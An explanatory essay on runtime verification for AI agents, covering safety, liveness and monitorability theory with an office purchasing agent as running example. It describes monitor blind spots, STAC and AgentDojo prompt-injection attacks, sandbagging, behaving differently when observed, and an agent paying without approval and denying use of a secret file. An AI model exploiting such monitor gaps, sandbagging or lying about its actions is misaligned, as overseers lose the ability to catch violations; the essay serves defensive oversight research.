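# Which AI safety requirements can a runtime monitor decide?

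## What does a runtime monitor see, and what is it asked to decide?

Runtime verification is the branch of computer science that checks a running system against a written requirement. A monitor, usually a small program, reads the system's steps one by one and reports whether the run has met the requirement, broken it, or so far done neither. Engineers attach monitors to software, chips and sensor networks. Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, in *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, trace the field under its current name to a 2001 workshop, and add that other communities had long studied monitoring under other names. The requirements are usually written in temporal logic, which Pnueli proposed for reasoning about programs in *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977).

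Researchers now apply runtime monitoring to AI agents. An agent here is a large language model that can use tools, such as a mailbox or a payment system, and chooses which tool to call, with what arguments and in what order. Suppose an office requires its agent to make no payment without approval, halt when told to, leak no confidential data and be honest. These requirements differ greatly in what a monitor can decide. A monitor can detect an unapproved payment as soon as the agent makes it, but however long it watches, it cannot prove that the agent will never halt. Even with a full log of the run, it may be unable to tell whether the agent leaked confidential data or lied.

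### Events, traces and verdicts

An event is one observable step of a system. For language-model agents, *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) counts user messages, the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results as events, but not the model's internal reasoning. Whoever builds the monitor decides which of these steps matter, which limits what the monitor can check. One of the paper's worked examples comes from STAC, a collection of attacks built from calls that look harmless individually. The agent searches a database, reads a record, calls a tool named "confirm_for_deletion" and then deletes something. The paper's simplest monitor looks only for approvals and risky actions, so it reduces the four calls to two events, an approval and a destructive action. This sequence satisfies the rule "no destructive action without an earlier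 approval", so the monitor raises no alarm. But because this monitor discards the calls' arguments, it could not detect an approval for one file followed by the deletion of another.

A trace is the sequence of events in one run. It may be finite or infinite, since many systems have no planned end. A monitor watching a live system sees only a prefix, which is the part of the trace produced so far. A trace contains more information than the run's result. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) compares two runs of an agent that answers questions about code. In the first, the agent searches the files, reads them and answers. In the second, it gives the same answer without looking anything up. Both runs pass a check of the answer, but only the first meets the requirement "search before answering".

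That requirement, like any requirement that each run meets or breaks on its own, amounts to the set of traces that comply with it. Bartocci and colleagues distinguish this set from the text that describes it, because an English sentence can be too vague to pick out one set.

A monitor is a procedure that reads a growing prefix and outputs a verdict: satisfied, violated or inconclusive. "Satisfied" and "violated" are final. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues) makes this a postulate and also requires every such verdict to rest on a finite prefix. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) adds two rules about timing. Under "impartiality", a monitor gives no final verdict while some continuation of the run could still overturn it. Under "anticipation", it gives the verdict as soon as all continuations agree. If a monitor follows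 both rules, "inconclusive" means that the run could still go either way.

### Watching, testing and proving

Testers run a system on chosen inputs, usually before release, and compare the outputs with the expected ones. A proof covers every run. Model checking, the automatic form of proof closest to monitoring, examines every run that a mathematical model of the system allows. A monitor examines only the run that is taking place. Leucker and Schallhart describe monitoring as passive testing, since nobody picks the inputs, and as "testing forever" when the monitor stays in the finished product.

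A model checker's result applies to the model, and the real program may behave a little differently. The number of states to examine also grows explosively. A monitor needs no model, so it can be used on a black box, and checking whether one trace belongs to a set is often computationally easier than checking whether all of a system's traces do. However, even a thousand runs without a violation do not prove that the next run will be free of one.

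Language models strengthen the case for monitoring. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, argues that proof before deployment is impractical for them because their output is random, they change with every update, and nobody can inspect their reasoning. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, reaches the same view of whole systems that contain a language model, and treats runtime verification as a complement to proof. Both arguments concern the model, so they don't rule out proofs about the ordinary code around it, such as a proof that a payment service rejects any request without a valid approval.

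### An office agent and three operators

One small example will serve throughout. An agent works in the purchasing department of a firm, and its monitor reads nine kinds of event.

| Event | What happens |
|---|---|
| read(secret) | The agent opens a confidential file |
| send(recipient, text) | The agent sends a message |
| approve(x) | A manager approves invoice x |
| pay(x) | The agent pays invoice x |
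| confirm(x) | The agent confirms to the payee that it has paid x |
| stop_request | A person tells the agent to stop |
| stopped | The agent halts |
| done | The agent finishes its task |
| say(p) | The agent asserts p to its user |

The confidential file holds the highest price that the firm will pay for some part. One morning the monitor reads these six events:

approve(17), pay(17), read(secret), send(supplier, "We offer 40 a unit"), say("I did not use the secret file"), pay(18).

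To state requirements on such a trace precisely, researchers mostly use linear temporal logic (LTL), which developed from Pnueli's proposal. We need only three of its operators here.

The operator G, read as "always", means that a condition holds now and at every later step. For example, G ¬send(press, text), where ¬ means "not", means that the agent must never send any text to the press.

"Eventually", written F, means that something holds now or at some later step. The formula F done requires the agent to finish its task at some point, however late.

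"Until", written U, joins two conditions. The second must become true at some step, and the first must hold at every earlier step. So ¬pay(18) U approve(18) requires a manager to approve invoice 18 and the agent not to pay it before then.

After the six events, the monitor's verdict on the first two formulas is "inconclusive" because the agent has neither written to the press nor finished, but might still do either. The payment of invoice 18 permanently violates the third formula. An approval one minute later would not change that verdict, and the approval of invoice 17 does not count for invoice 18.

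The U formula also requires that approval eventually come, which the office may not want. If no manager ever approves invoice 18 and the agent never pays it, nobody has done anything wrong, but the formula is false. "Weak until", written W, does not require the second condition to come true, and it is usually the better reading of "no payment without approval".

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses weak until in this way for an agent that books business trips. The agent may not book a train or flight on a route until it has checked that route's distance, so checking Toronto–Chicago does not permit it to book Toronto–Montreal. A second rule uses G to forbid booking a flight on a route once a check has returned less than 500 km. An agent that checks the distance and then does nothing obeys both rules, so *MENTOR* adds an F formula that requires a successful booking before the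 run ends.

The operators can also be combined. For example, the formula G(pay(x) → F confirm(x)), where the arrow means "if … then", requires that a confirmation eventually follow every payment.

### Three things a monitor may lack

In the morning's trace, the agent has paid invoice 17 but has not confirmed it. No one can tell yet whether it has broken the confirmation rule, because the confirmation may still come as long as the run continues. Elkoussy and Perez meet the same problem in their system, which checks each tool call before the agent makes it. A rule that something must eventually happen cannot fail before the run ends, so they postpone such rules until then. A model checker can avoid this problem when the system has finitely many states. If such a system returns to an earlier state, it can repeat the same loop forever, so a finite part of a run is enough to identify an infinite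 one. Leucker and Schallhart explain that a monitor cannot do the same because it sees only some of the system's variables, and two moments that look the same in the log may differ in the variables it leaves out.

A different requirement is that the secret file make no difference to what the supplier sees. The message "We offer 40 a unit" contains nothing visibly confidential. But if the agent would have offered 30 had the file named a lower limit, the supplier has learned something about the limit. Watching this run for longer can't settle the question, because the answer depends on a run that never took place. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) includes several common requirements for AI systems in this group, among them that one customer's data not leak to another and that a model not behave differently when it believes someone is observing it. Each concerns a difference between two runs,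 which makes it a hyperproperty, a requirement on a set of runs taken together.

Sometimes the relevant fact is not in the record. For example, a trace may show that the agent said "I did not use the secret file" without showing whether that is true or whether the agent had any belief about it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar problem with sandbagging, or doing badly on purpose, for instance in a safety test. It is hard to tell a deliberate failure from a lack of ability by looking only at the model's actions. Xu counts sandbagging among the requirements that need two runs, which is compatible with the system card's description. The monitor needs a second run if sandbagging means doing worse under test than elsewhere, but if it means intending to do worse, the missing fact is inside the model.

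The record could also include the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it acts. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists the conditions that must hold for this to help. The model must need the text for complex reasoning, the text must be readable and match the computation behind it, and the monitor must catch the harm and do so better than it would from actions alone.

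A log may also lack ordinary facts, such as whether an action was approved. Kekatos and colleagues ran their approval rules over AgentDojo, a public collection of recorded agent runs, some with malicious instructions planted in the material the agent reads. Their logic could express the right rule, but the recordings contain no approvals, so every risky action looked unapproved and the rules only flagged certain types of action. On runs of the older model GPT-4o, they flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks and 29.3% of the harmless runs. In the banking tasks, where legitimate work also involves moving money, the figures were 97.4% and 79.2%.

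The three kinds of gap are worth distinguishing because they need different repairs. A deadline for confirmations gives the monitor a violation it can detect, but doesn't help with the supplier's email. Rerunning the negotiation with a different price limit may expose that leak. Better logging would have let the monitor check the approval rules.

"Monitorability" here is a feature of a requirement. Havelund and Peled (2023) define it in *Monitorability for Runtime Verification* as the ability to give a positive or negative verdict after a finite prefix. Recent AI work also uses the word for how much a monitor can infer from a model's actions and written reasoning. In that sense, it is a feature of the model and also of the monitor reading it, as Guan, Wang and colleagues point out in *Monitoring Monitorability*.

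### Detecting, confirming and preventing

A single email to the press shows that the agent has broken G ¬send(press, text), but if the run has no fixed end, no finite observation can show that the agent has kept it. Aceto and colleagues give this as the standard example of the limits of monitoring: for a rule of the form "bad things never happen", a finite observation can establish a violation but generally not compliance. In practice, a day without an alarm does not prove that the agent has behaved well. The reverse holds for F done, where finishing the task confirms compliance at once but no finite delay proves failure. The theory of safety and liveness makes this asymmetry precise.

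Runtime verification in the strict sense only detects violations, as Leucker and Schallhart stress, and leaves the program to carry on as before. An alarm can prevent harm only if it comes early enough and something acts on it. Kekatos and colleagues measured how early alarms came in 1,931 successful AgentDojo attacks. In 52.4% of them, some rule fired before the final harmful call, typically one call earlier. In 17.7%, the first alarm came at the harmful call itself, which is soon enough only if the monitor can hold the call back while it checks. In the remaining 29.9%, no rule fired. These figures probably overstate how many attacks a monitor could prevent, because the same rules fire on many harmless runs, and some of the early alarms may have had little to do with the attack. The researchers also replayed old recordings, so nobody knows what the agents would have done if a monitor had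 refused the call.

Discussions of what a monitor can decide in principle usually make three assumptions. The first is that the record is complete and in order, with every event of the listed kinds included. The second is that events are labelled correctly, so if the log lists approve(17), a manager really did approve invoice 17. The third is that the agent cannot alter the monitor. Bartocci and colleagues express this third assumption by counting the monitor as part of the "trusted computing base", the components that must work correctly for any guarantee to hold. Real logs of language-model agents often violate the first two assumptions, but if no monitor can decide a requirement from a perfect record, missing or mislabelled events won't make it decidable.

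## What can a finite part of one run settle?

Even with a perfect log and unlimited computing power, a monitor observes only a finite prefix of a run, and the agent may do anything next. Whether the monitor can reach a verdict then depends only on which infinite traces comply with the requirement and whether a finite prefix is enough to distinguish them from the rest. The classical theory treats every run as infinite because the monitor of a live system has no agreed time to stop waiting.

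### Good and bad prefixes

A finite prefix of a run is a bad prefix for a requirement if every continuation violates the requirement, and a good prefix if every continuation satisfies it. Both terms come from a 2001 paper on model checking by Kupferman and Vardi. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, uses them to define a monitor that outputs "violated" on every bad prefix, "satisfied" on every good prefix and "inconclusive" on all others.

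The morning's six events form a bad prefix for ¬pay(18) U approve(18), the approval rule for invoice 18. The first five events do not, since approval could still have come in time. A bad prefix stays bad as it grows, so the monitor can report the violation at the shortest one, which ends with pay(18). If the morning had begun with approve(18), that event alone would have been a good prefix, because the formula doesn't restrict anything after the approval.

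Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç, in *Quantitative Safety and Liveness*, explain the same idea with an imaginary "ghost monitor". It keeps the set of outcomes that are still possible, which for most requirements starts as {true, false}. The monitor removes "true" after a bad prefix and "false" after a good one, and never adds either back.

### Safety, co-safety and liveness

Lamport introduced safety and liveness in 1977, in a paper on proving multiprocess programs correct. Informally, a safety property means that something bad never happens, and a liveness property means that something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider gave the standard definition of liveness in *Defining Liveness* (1985).

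A requirement is a safety property if every trace that breaks it has a bad prefix. "The agent never emails the press" is a safety property because the trace up to the first such email is a bad prefix. A requirement is a co-safety property if every trace that meets it has a good prefix. F done ("done" eventually occurs) is a co-safety property because the trace up to the first "done" is a good prefix. A requirement is a liveness property if it has no bad prefix, which means every finite prefix has at least one continuation that meets the requirement.

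The negation of a safety property is always a co-safety property. Liveness is different from co-safety, and it rules out only the detection of violations. For example, F done is a liveness property because an agent that has not finished may always finish later, but a monitor can confirm it once the agent finishes. The theory is therefore misstated when it is shortened, as it often is, to "a monitor can handle safety but not liveness". Henzinger and colleagues themselves write in passing that safety is easy to monitor while liveness is not. Confirmation is ruled out when a requirement has no good prefix, and *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) calls such a requirement a "morbidity" property. Only when a requirement is both a liveness and a morbidity property is a monitor unable, from the start, to ever reach either verdict.

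The only requirement that is both a safety property and a liveness property is the empty one, which every trace meets. Every trace that violates a safety property has a bad prefix, and a liveness property has no bad prefixes, so no trace can violate a requirement that belongs to both classes. Many useful requirements belong to neither class, including the approval rule for invoice 18. It has a bad prefix, so it is not a liveness property. But a run in which nobody ever approves or pays the invoice breaks the rule without producing a bad prefix, so the rule is not a safety property either.

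### Splitting a requirement into two parts

Alpern and Schneider also proved that every trace property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so any requirement on single runs can be written as a safety requirement and a liveness requirement that must both hold.

Let P be the set of traces that comply with the requirement. The closure of P is the set of all infinite traces whose finite prefixes each begin some trace in P. It contains P, but it can also contain traces that violate the requirement. For example, an agent that works forever without finishing violates F done. Every finite prefix of its run also begins some run in which the agent does finish, so the endless run is still in the closure of F done. Mathematicians would call it a limit of compliant runs, because some compliant run matches it up to any finite length.

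1. The closure contains P, because every prefix of a trace in P begins a trace in P, namely that trace itself.
2. The closure is a safety property. If a trace lies outside it, some prefix u of that trace begins no trace in P. Every other continuation of u has the same defect and lies outside the closure too, so u is a bad prefix for the closure.
3. Let L contain all traces in P together with all traces outside the closure. L is a liveness property. To see this, take any finite prefix u. If u begins a trace in P, that trace is in L. If u begins no trace in P, all its continuations lie outside the closure, and so they are in L. Either way u has a continuation in L.
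4. The closure and L have exactly P in common. A trace in L that also lies in the closure can only have entered L as a member of P, and every member of P belongs to both sets.

For ¬pay(18) U approve(18), the closure adds the runs in which invoice 18 is never approved or paid, which gives the weak-until version of the rule, "no payment without approval". L contains every run except the added ones, so it is equivalent to F(pay(18) ∨ approve(18)), where ∨ means "or". The more natural liveness requirement F approve(18) would work equally well, but the construction yields the weakest liveness part that works.

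Amjad and colleagues prove the theorem by starting from co-safety properties. They take out the largest co-safety property contained in P, show that what remains has no good prefixes, and then obtain Alpern and Schneider's version by negation. They checked all their proofs in Isabelle, a program that verifies each step.

P and its closure have the same bad prefixes. A prefix that begins no trace in P also begins none in the closure, and the reverse holds because the closure contains P. An office that only wants to catch violations can therefore monitor just the safety part of each rule and miss no violation that a monitor for the full rule would catch. On invoice 18, monitors for the until and weak-until formulas raise exactly the same alarms, because the until formula's added requirement that approval eventually come never triggers one.

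### When no verdict can ever come

An inconclusive verdict may be temporary or permanent. Pnueli and Zaks separated the two cases in 2006 by defining a requirement as monitorable after a given prefix if some finite continuation of that prefix settles whether the requirement is satisfied or violated. Bauer and colleagues call a prefix "ugly" if it has no such continuation, and they call a requirement monitorable if it has no ugly prefix. After an ugly prefix, the operator can switch the monitor off because it will never reach a verdict.

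Every finite log is an ugly prefix for the confirmation rule, G(pay(x) → F confirm(x)). A finite log contains finitely many payments, so however many are unconfirmed, the agent could still comply by confirming them all and never paying again. It could also break the rule by making one more payment and never confirming it. The log is therefore neither good nor bad. The same argument applies to every longer finite log, so no finite continuation can settle the verdict.

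Amjad and colleagues consider the same kind of rule, that every request eventually receives an acknowledgement, and conclude that no runtime monitor will ever be useful for it. They are right about final verdicts, but the conclusion is a little too strong, since an office may well want a monitor to list the payments that still await confirmation. The office could also change the rule. Henzinger and colleagues contrast "every request eventually receives a grant" with "no second request before the first has received its grant". The office's version of the second rule would forbid a new payment while an earlier one remains unconfirmed. This is a safety property, because a monitor can see the violation when the second payment is made. The new rule doesn't catch an agent that pays once, never confirms and never pays again, but it limits the backlog to one payment and needs no clock.

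Combining infinitely many monitorable requirements can also produce one that is not monitorable. Suppose an agent must send its manager at least one report. A monitor can confirm this after the first report, and it can confirm "at least two reports" after the second. For every number n, "at least n reports" is a co-safety property. Requiring all of these at once means that the agent must send infinitely many reports, which a monitor can neither confirm nor refute from a finite log. Amjad and colleagues prove that combining finitely many monitorable requirements always produces a monitorable one. If two requirements are both monitorable, any prefix has a continuation that settles the first. If the first is violated, so is the pair. If it is satisfied, a further continuation settles the second requirement and therefore the pair.

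### Five requirements compared

The five short formulas in the table cover most of the possible cases. In the violations column, "always" means that every run that breaks the formula has a bad prefix, "sometimes" means that only some of those runs do, and "never" means that none do. The last column uses the same words for compliant runs and good prefixes.

| Formula | Reading in the office | Can a monitor detect violations? | Can it confirm compliance? |
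|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬b | The agent never emails the press | Always | Never |
| F s | The agent finishes its task | Never | Always |
| (¬b) U s | A manager approves invoice 18, and the agent does not pay it before then | Sometimes | Always |
| G F r | The agent reports to its manager again and again, without end | Never | Never |
| (G ¬f) ∧ (F s) | The agent never emails the press, and it finishes its task | Sometimes | Never |

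G ¬b is a safety property and F s is a co-safety property. A finite part of a run can therefore show that G ¬b is violated but not that it holds, and the reverse is true for F s. The approval rule (¬b) U s is also a co-safety property, but unlike F s, it has some detectable violations, because a payment before approval breaks the rule whatever happens later.

The formula G F r, "always eventually r", means that r, here a report, must happen infinitely often. However many reports a log contains, it may continue with regular reports or with none. So every prefix is ugly, as with the confirmation rule.

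The formula (G ¬f) ∧ (F s) requires that the agent never email the press (G ¬f) and that it eventually finish its task (F s). An email to the press is a bad prefix, meaning that nothing the agent does afterwards can make the run comply, so the monitor can report a violation. But the monitor can never confirm compliance, since an agent that has finished its task without emailing the press may still do so later. And if the agent runs forever without emailing the press or finishing its task, it breaks the rule, but the monitor can never detect this.

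An endless run in which the agent finishes its task and then only reads files complies with this rule. An endless run in which it only reads files from the beginning does not, yet the monitor outputs "inconclusive" forever on both. Bauer and colleagues make this point with a different formula. Pure safety properties differ because a run that never triggers an alarm has complied. The monitor cannot know this at any finite moment, but a long run without an alarm is at least some evidence of compliance. Under the combined rule, even an infinite run without an alarm may not have complied.

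The scale of always, sometimes and never follows Peled and Havelund's *Refining the Safety–Liveness Classification of Temporal Properties According to Monitorability*, which connects Lamport's classes to the verdicts a monitor can be expected to reach. A property may be always, sometimes or never finitely refutable, and always, sometimes or never finitely satisfiable, which gives six classes. Amjad and colleagues match "always refutable" with safety, "always satisfiable" with co-safety, "never refutable" with liveness and "never satisfiable" with morbidity.

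These classes do not determine whether a requirement is monitorable. The formula (F s) ∨ (G F r) means "the agent finishes, or it reports without end", and ((¬f) U s) ∨ (G F r) means "the agent finishes without emailing the press first, or it reports without end". A monitor can never detect a violation of either formula, and it can only sometimes confirm compliance. Under the first formula, the agent can always still finish, so a verdict always remains possible. Under the second, once the agent emails the press before finishing, it can comply only by reporting without end. No finite prefix can show whether it will, so the prefix is ugly from that email on.

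### What does "monitorable" promise?

The rule (G ¬f) ∧ (F s) has no ugly prefix, because whatever has happened so far, one email to the press would settle the verdict, if it is not settled already. The rule is therefore monitorable on Pnueli and Zaks's definition. Aceto and colleagues open their paper with this formula because several other definitions exclude it, including Schneider's, Viswanathan and Kim's, and one they had used earlier themselves. These definitions admit only safety properties, and not always all of them. Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier (2011) explain in *What can you Verify and Enforce at Runtime?* that Viswanathan and Kim, for example, also require that a computer program be able to list all the bad prefixes. This requirement excludes safety properties that no program can check, which are of little use to an engineer.

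The stricter definitions of monitorability require a monitor to detect every violation. Pnueli and Zaks require much less, only that a verdict always remain possible. Suppose we combine the confirmation rule and the press ban into "the agent eventually confirms every payment, and it never emails the press". This rule is monitorable in their sense because an email to the press would violate it at any time. Yet the monitor still cannot determine whether the agent confirms its payments. Amjad and colleagues use the reverse construction in a proof. They take a property over two events and add a third event that satisfies it outright, which makes the new property monitorable however hard the original was. An office that writes twenty rules for its agent should therefore check each rule separately, since the whole list could be monitorable only because of a single press ban.

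Pnueli and Zaks's definition can be read in two ways. They defined monitorability only relative to a given prefix, so anyone who wants to call a requirement itself monitorable must decide whether the test has to succeed after every prefix or only after some prefix. Falcone and colleagues take it to mean every prefix, which agrees with Bauer and colleagues' definition. But Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues observe in *An Operational Guide to Monitorability with Applications to Regular Properties*, the longer version of their paper, that Pnueli and Zaks call a property non-monitorable when the test fails after all prefixes, which fits "some" better. The formula ((¬f) U s) ∨ (G F r) is monitorable under the "some" reading but not under the "every" reading. An immediate finish (s) satisfies it, but if an email to the press (f) comes first, the formula depends on whether r happens infinitely often,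 which no finite prefix can settle.

A practical reason to prefer the "every" reading is that it prevents two monitorable rules from combining into a rule with only ugly prefixes, which the "some" reading allows. Suppose that one rule requires endless reports unless the agent's first event is read(secret), and another requires endless reports unless its first event is something else. On the "some" reading, each rule is monitorable because some first event satisfies it immediately. But any first event excuses the agent from only one of the rules, so together they require endless reports, and no monitor can ever give a verdict on that requirement.

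Aceto and colleagues order the definitions by how strong a guarantee a monitor has to give, without choosing one as the best. Fewer requirements qualify under the definitions that demand stronger guarantees.

| Guarantee | What the monitor must do | Formulas that reach this level but no higher |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Never give a wrong verdict | G F r |
| Informative | Also reach a verdict on at least one run | ((¬f) U s) ∨ (G F r) |
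| Persistently informative | Also keep some verdict within reach after every prefix | (G ¬f) ∧ (F s) |
| Partially complete | Also catch every violation, or else confirm every compliant run | G ¬b; F s; (¬b) U s |
| Complete | Catch every violation and confirm every compliant run | None of the formulas above |

Soundness alone is a weak condition, because a monitor that never gives a verdict is sound for every requirement. The "informative" level matches the "some prefix" reading of Pnueli and Zaks, and "persistently informative" matches the "every prefix" reading. Partially complete monitors exist for exactly the safety and co-safety properties.

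Almost no requirement has a complete monitor in this framework, because a run can stop at any point, even before its first event. A complete monitor would therefore have to give a verdict on the empty run. Its verdicts are final, so that verdict would hold for every run, and only a requirement that all runs meet or all runs break could have a complete monitor. If runs are always infinite, a few more requirements have one, such as "the agent's first event is an approval", which a monitor can decide after one event. Amjad and colleagues show that, in the infinite case, the requirements with complete monitors are exactly those that are both safety and co-safety properties.

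The guarantee an engineer needs depends on the monitor's purpose. Aceto and colleagues give the example of a monitor that checks data from an untrusted supplier before a critical component uses it, which has to catch every violation. A weaker guarantee may be enough if the purpose is to find some bugs that would otherwise go unnoticed. The ban on emailing the press should also have a monitor that catches every violation, and the office can have one. For "finish the task and never email the press", the office can have the same alarm for emails, but not one for an agent that never finishes.

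Aceto and colleagues found that a definition of monitorability proposed by Falcone and colleagues admits more requirements than Falcone and colleagues had claimed. The definition was meant to address a problem with requirements such as "p always holds, or q eventually does", for which a monitor outputs the same "don't know" whether p has held throughout or has already failed. It counts a requirement as monitorable if the monitor never gives the same verdict to a finite trace that currently complies and one that currently does not. Falcone and colleagues claimed that, in one version of the definition, exactly the safety and co-safety properties pass. But "always eventually s" also passes when the property covers infinite traces only, even though no monitor can ever judge it, because no finite trace complies with it and so there is no pair of traces to compare.

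### How common are requirements that no monitor can settle?

*From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* (Mascle, Neider and colleagues, 2018) attributes the usual figure of 44% to Bauer and colleagues, whose paper shows what they counted.

Bauer and colleagues took their formulas from a public collection that Dwyer and colleagues had compiled in a survey of specifications for concurrent and reactive systems. Of the 447 specifications in the collection, 108 were labeled LTL. Eleven of those were incomplete or not really LTL, leaving 97. A program translated each formula into the smallest possible finite-state monitor. Ugly prefixes are easy to find in such a monitor because they lead to a state from which it can never reach a verdict.

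For 43 of the 97 formulas (44.3%), the monitor had a single state and always output "inconclusive". A later passage of the same paper gives 44, which would be 45.4%, but 43 is probably correct because the paper also gives the number of remaining formulas as 54 and plots their results.

So for the 44%, a monitor is useless from the first event. The other 54 formulas had no ugly prefixes, so the collection contained none for which a monitor starts out useful and later becomes useless. A monitor may still miss some violations of those 54, because they meet the "every prefix" definition, which the combination of a press ban and an unmonitorable rule also meets.

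The figure also doesn't show what share of the rules for AI agents would fail. The sample reflects what engineers of concurrent systems chose to write down, and one of the collection's standard patterns is "response", in which one event must always be followed by another. The confirmation rule has this form. The share that fails would be much lower in a set made up mainly of prohibitions and higher in one full of "must eventually respond" rules.

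Mascle and colleagues repeated the experiment with a version of LTL that has five truth values and grades how badly a run breaks a formula. For "p always holds", the grades distinguish runs in which p holds throughout, from some point on, infinitely often, at least once, or never. With the definition of monitorability adapted to these grades, all the formulas became monitorable. The monitor can now answer some easier questions. It can rule out "throughout" once p has failed, and "never" once p has held. But no finite prefix lets it distinguish a run in which p eventually holds for good from one in which p both holds and fails infinitely often.

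## How should a run that has stopped, or not yet stopped, be judged?

Most agent runs end, as when the office agent finishes paying its invoices and someone closes the session. Classical LTL is defined only over infinite traces, so anyone who applies a formula to a log of forty events must first decide whether to treat the log as the whole run or as the beginning of a run that continues. This choice can change the verdict on the same log from "satisfied" to "inconclusive" or even "violated".

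### Two readings of one log

LTLf treats the log as the whole run. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013), define it with the operators of LTL and two truth values, true and false. If the log's steps run from 0 to n, the operators have these meanings at step i:

- X φ ("next") holds if there is a step i + 1 and φ holds there.
- F φ holds if φ holds at some step from i to n.
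- G φ holds if φ holds at every step from i to n.
- φ U ψ holds if ψ holds at some step j from i to n, and φ holds at every step from i up to but not including j.

A log satisfies a formula if the formula holds at step 0. The log ends at step n, and nothing after that counts. The agent must therefore do anything required "eventually" by step n, and a prohibition applies only up to and including that step.

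Three-valued LTL, which Bauer and colleagues used in the monitor described in the previous section, treats the log as a prefix. A formula is true on its good prefixes, false on its bad ones and inconclusive on all others.

Suppose that the office agent produces these four events:

approve(17), pay(17), send(manager, "Invoice 17 is paid"), done.

The table gives the verdicts after the third and fourth events. As before, b is an email to the press, s is the end of the task and r is a report to the manager.

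| Formula | LTLf after the report | LTLf after "done" | Three-valued LTL after the report | Three-valued LTL after "done" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬b | True | True | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| F s | False | True | Inconclusive | True |
| G F r | True | False | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |

The LTLf verdict on F s changes from false to true, and the verdict on G F r changes from true to false. Each verdict is correct for a run that stops at that point, but a monitor that reported the earlier verdicts as final while the agent was still working would have to retract both. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2008) argue in *The good, the bad, and the ugly* that any two-valued logic has this problem on a live run, because it must evaluate every inconclusive prefix as either true or false.

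Their objection doesn't apply to a finished run, which has no continuations. The three-valued reading causes trouble for such a run. If someone has closed the session after "done", the agent can no longer email the press, but the three-valued verdict on G ¬b is still "inconclusive".

### "Again and again" in a run that ends

On an endless trace, G F r requires infinitely many reports, while F G r requires every event from some point on to be a report. In LTLf, which is defined on finite traces, the two formulas mean the same thing.

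G F r requires a report at or after every step. No step follows the last one, so the last event must itself be a report, and that report also satisfies the requirement for every earlier step. F G r requires an unbroken stretch of reports that lasts until the end of the log. Such a stretch must include the last event and can consist of that event alone. Both formulas therefore reduce to "r holds at the last step".

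The verdict therefore depends on where the record was cut. An agent that reports daily for a month violates G F r if it opens one more file before the session closes, while an agent that stays silent for a month satisfies it if its last act is to send a report. In the four-event log, swapping the report and "done" would change the verdict, and so would failing to record "done".

De Giacomo and Vardi conclude that nesting "always" and "eventually" directly is pointless in LTLf. Nesting them with an "if … then" in between still works. On a finished log, the confirmation rule, G(pay(x) → F confirm(x)), requires a confirmation after every payment before the log ends, as an office would expect. An office that wants regular reports could likewise require a report after every payment.

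An endless run can follow some sets of rules that a finite run can't. Suppose the office requires a report after every payment and a new payment after every report. An endless run can comply by alternating between them, but a finite run that contains a payment can't, because the last payment or report in the log is never followed by the other. De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali use a formula of this kind in *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces* to show how much a formula's meaning can differ between endless and finite runs.

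They also worked out when an engineer can ignore the difference between finite and infinite traces. Researchers in planning and business-process modelling had often reused tools for infinite traces by adding an "end" event that repeats forever, with every other proposition false from then on. De Giacomo and colleagues showed that this padding changes the verdict for some formulas, although some researchers had assumed it never does. They also showed that a standard LTL tool can check in advance whether a given formula is affected.

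Of 18 common rule patterns for business processes, 17 passed the check, including those behind the confirmation rule and "no payment without approval". The exception was meant to stop task b from directly following task a. Its usual formula contains X, which requires a next step, so on a finite trace it also forbids a from being the last task. Padding is also safe for G ¬b and F s, but not for G F r. The padding contains no reports, so it makes G F r false even if the last real event was a report.

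### Building a three-valued monitor

The definition of three-valued LTL refers to all infinite continuations of a prefix, which no program can try one by one. Bauer and colleagues avoid this by turning a formula φ, before the run starts, into a small machine that reads one event at a time.

1. **Negation.** Write down both φ and ¬φ.
2. **Automata.** Translate each formula into a Büchi automaton, a finite-state machine that reads infinite traces. It accepts a trace if it can read it along some path that visits an accepting state infinitely often.
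3. **Emptiness check.** For each state of each automaton, find out whether the automaton could accept any infinite trace starting from that state. This amounts to looking for a reachable loop that contains an accepting state.
4. **Finite prefixes.** Keep the states and transitions, but let the machine read finite prefixes, and make exactly those states accepting that passed the emptiness check. The machine for φ now accepts the prefixes that can still lead to compliance, and the machine for ¬φ accepts those that can still lead to a violation.
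5. **Determinisation.** A machine from step 4 may have several possible states after the same prefix. Replace it with one that has a single state for each such set of possibilities.
6. **Product.** Run the two machines side by side. If the machine for φ rejects the prefix, output "violated". If the machine for ¬φ rejects it, output "satisfied". If both accept it, output "inconclusive".
7. **Minimisation.** Merge states that give the same outputs whatever happens next.

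The approval rule ¬pay(18) U approve(18) makes a short example. Only three kinds of event matter to it: approve(18), pay(18) and everything else.

The automaton for the rule starts in a state called "waiting". On approve(18) it moves to "approved" and stays there whatever follows. It has no move for pay(18) from "waiting", and it stays in "waiting" on any other event. The automaton for the negation also starts in "waiting", but it moves to "paid" on pay(18) and has no move for approve(18). All four states pass the emptiness check. From the first automaton's "waiting", approval can still come, and from the second's, the run can go on forever without approval. Determinisation adds a rejecting state to each automaton for the missing moves.

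The product then has three reachable states:

| Events so far | Machine for the rule | Machine for its negation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither approve(18) nor pay(18) | Waiting | Waiting | Inconclusive |
| approve(18) came first | Approved | Rejecting | Satisfied |
| pay(18) came first | Rejecting | Paid | Violated |

On the morning's log from the first section, the monitor stays in the top row for five events and moves to the bottom row when the agent pays invoice 18. Bauer and colleagues work through the same formula for a C++ program that must not start a thread before it finishes initialising. Their product has four states, which minimisation reduces to three.

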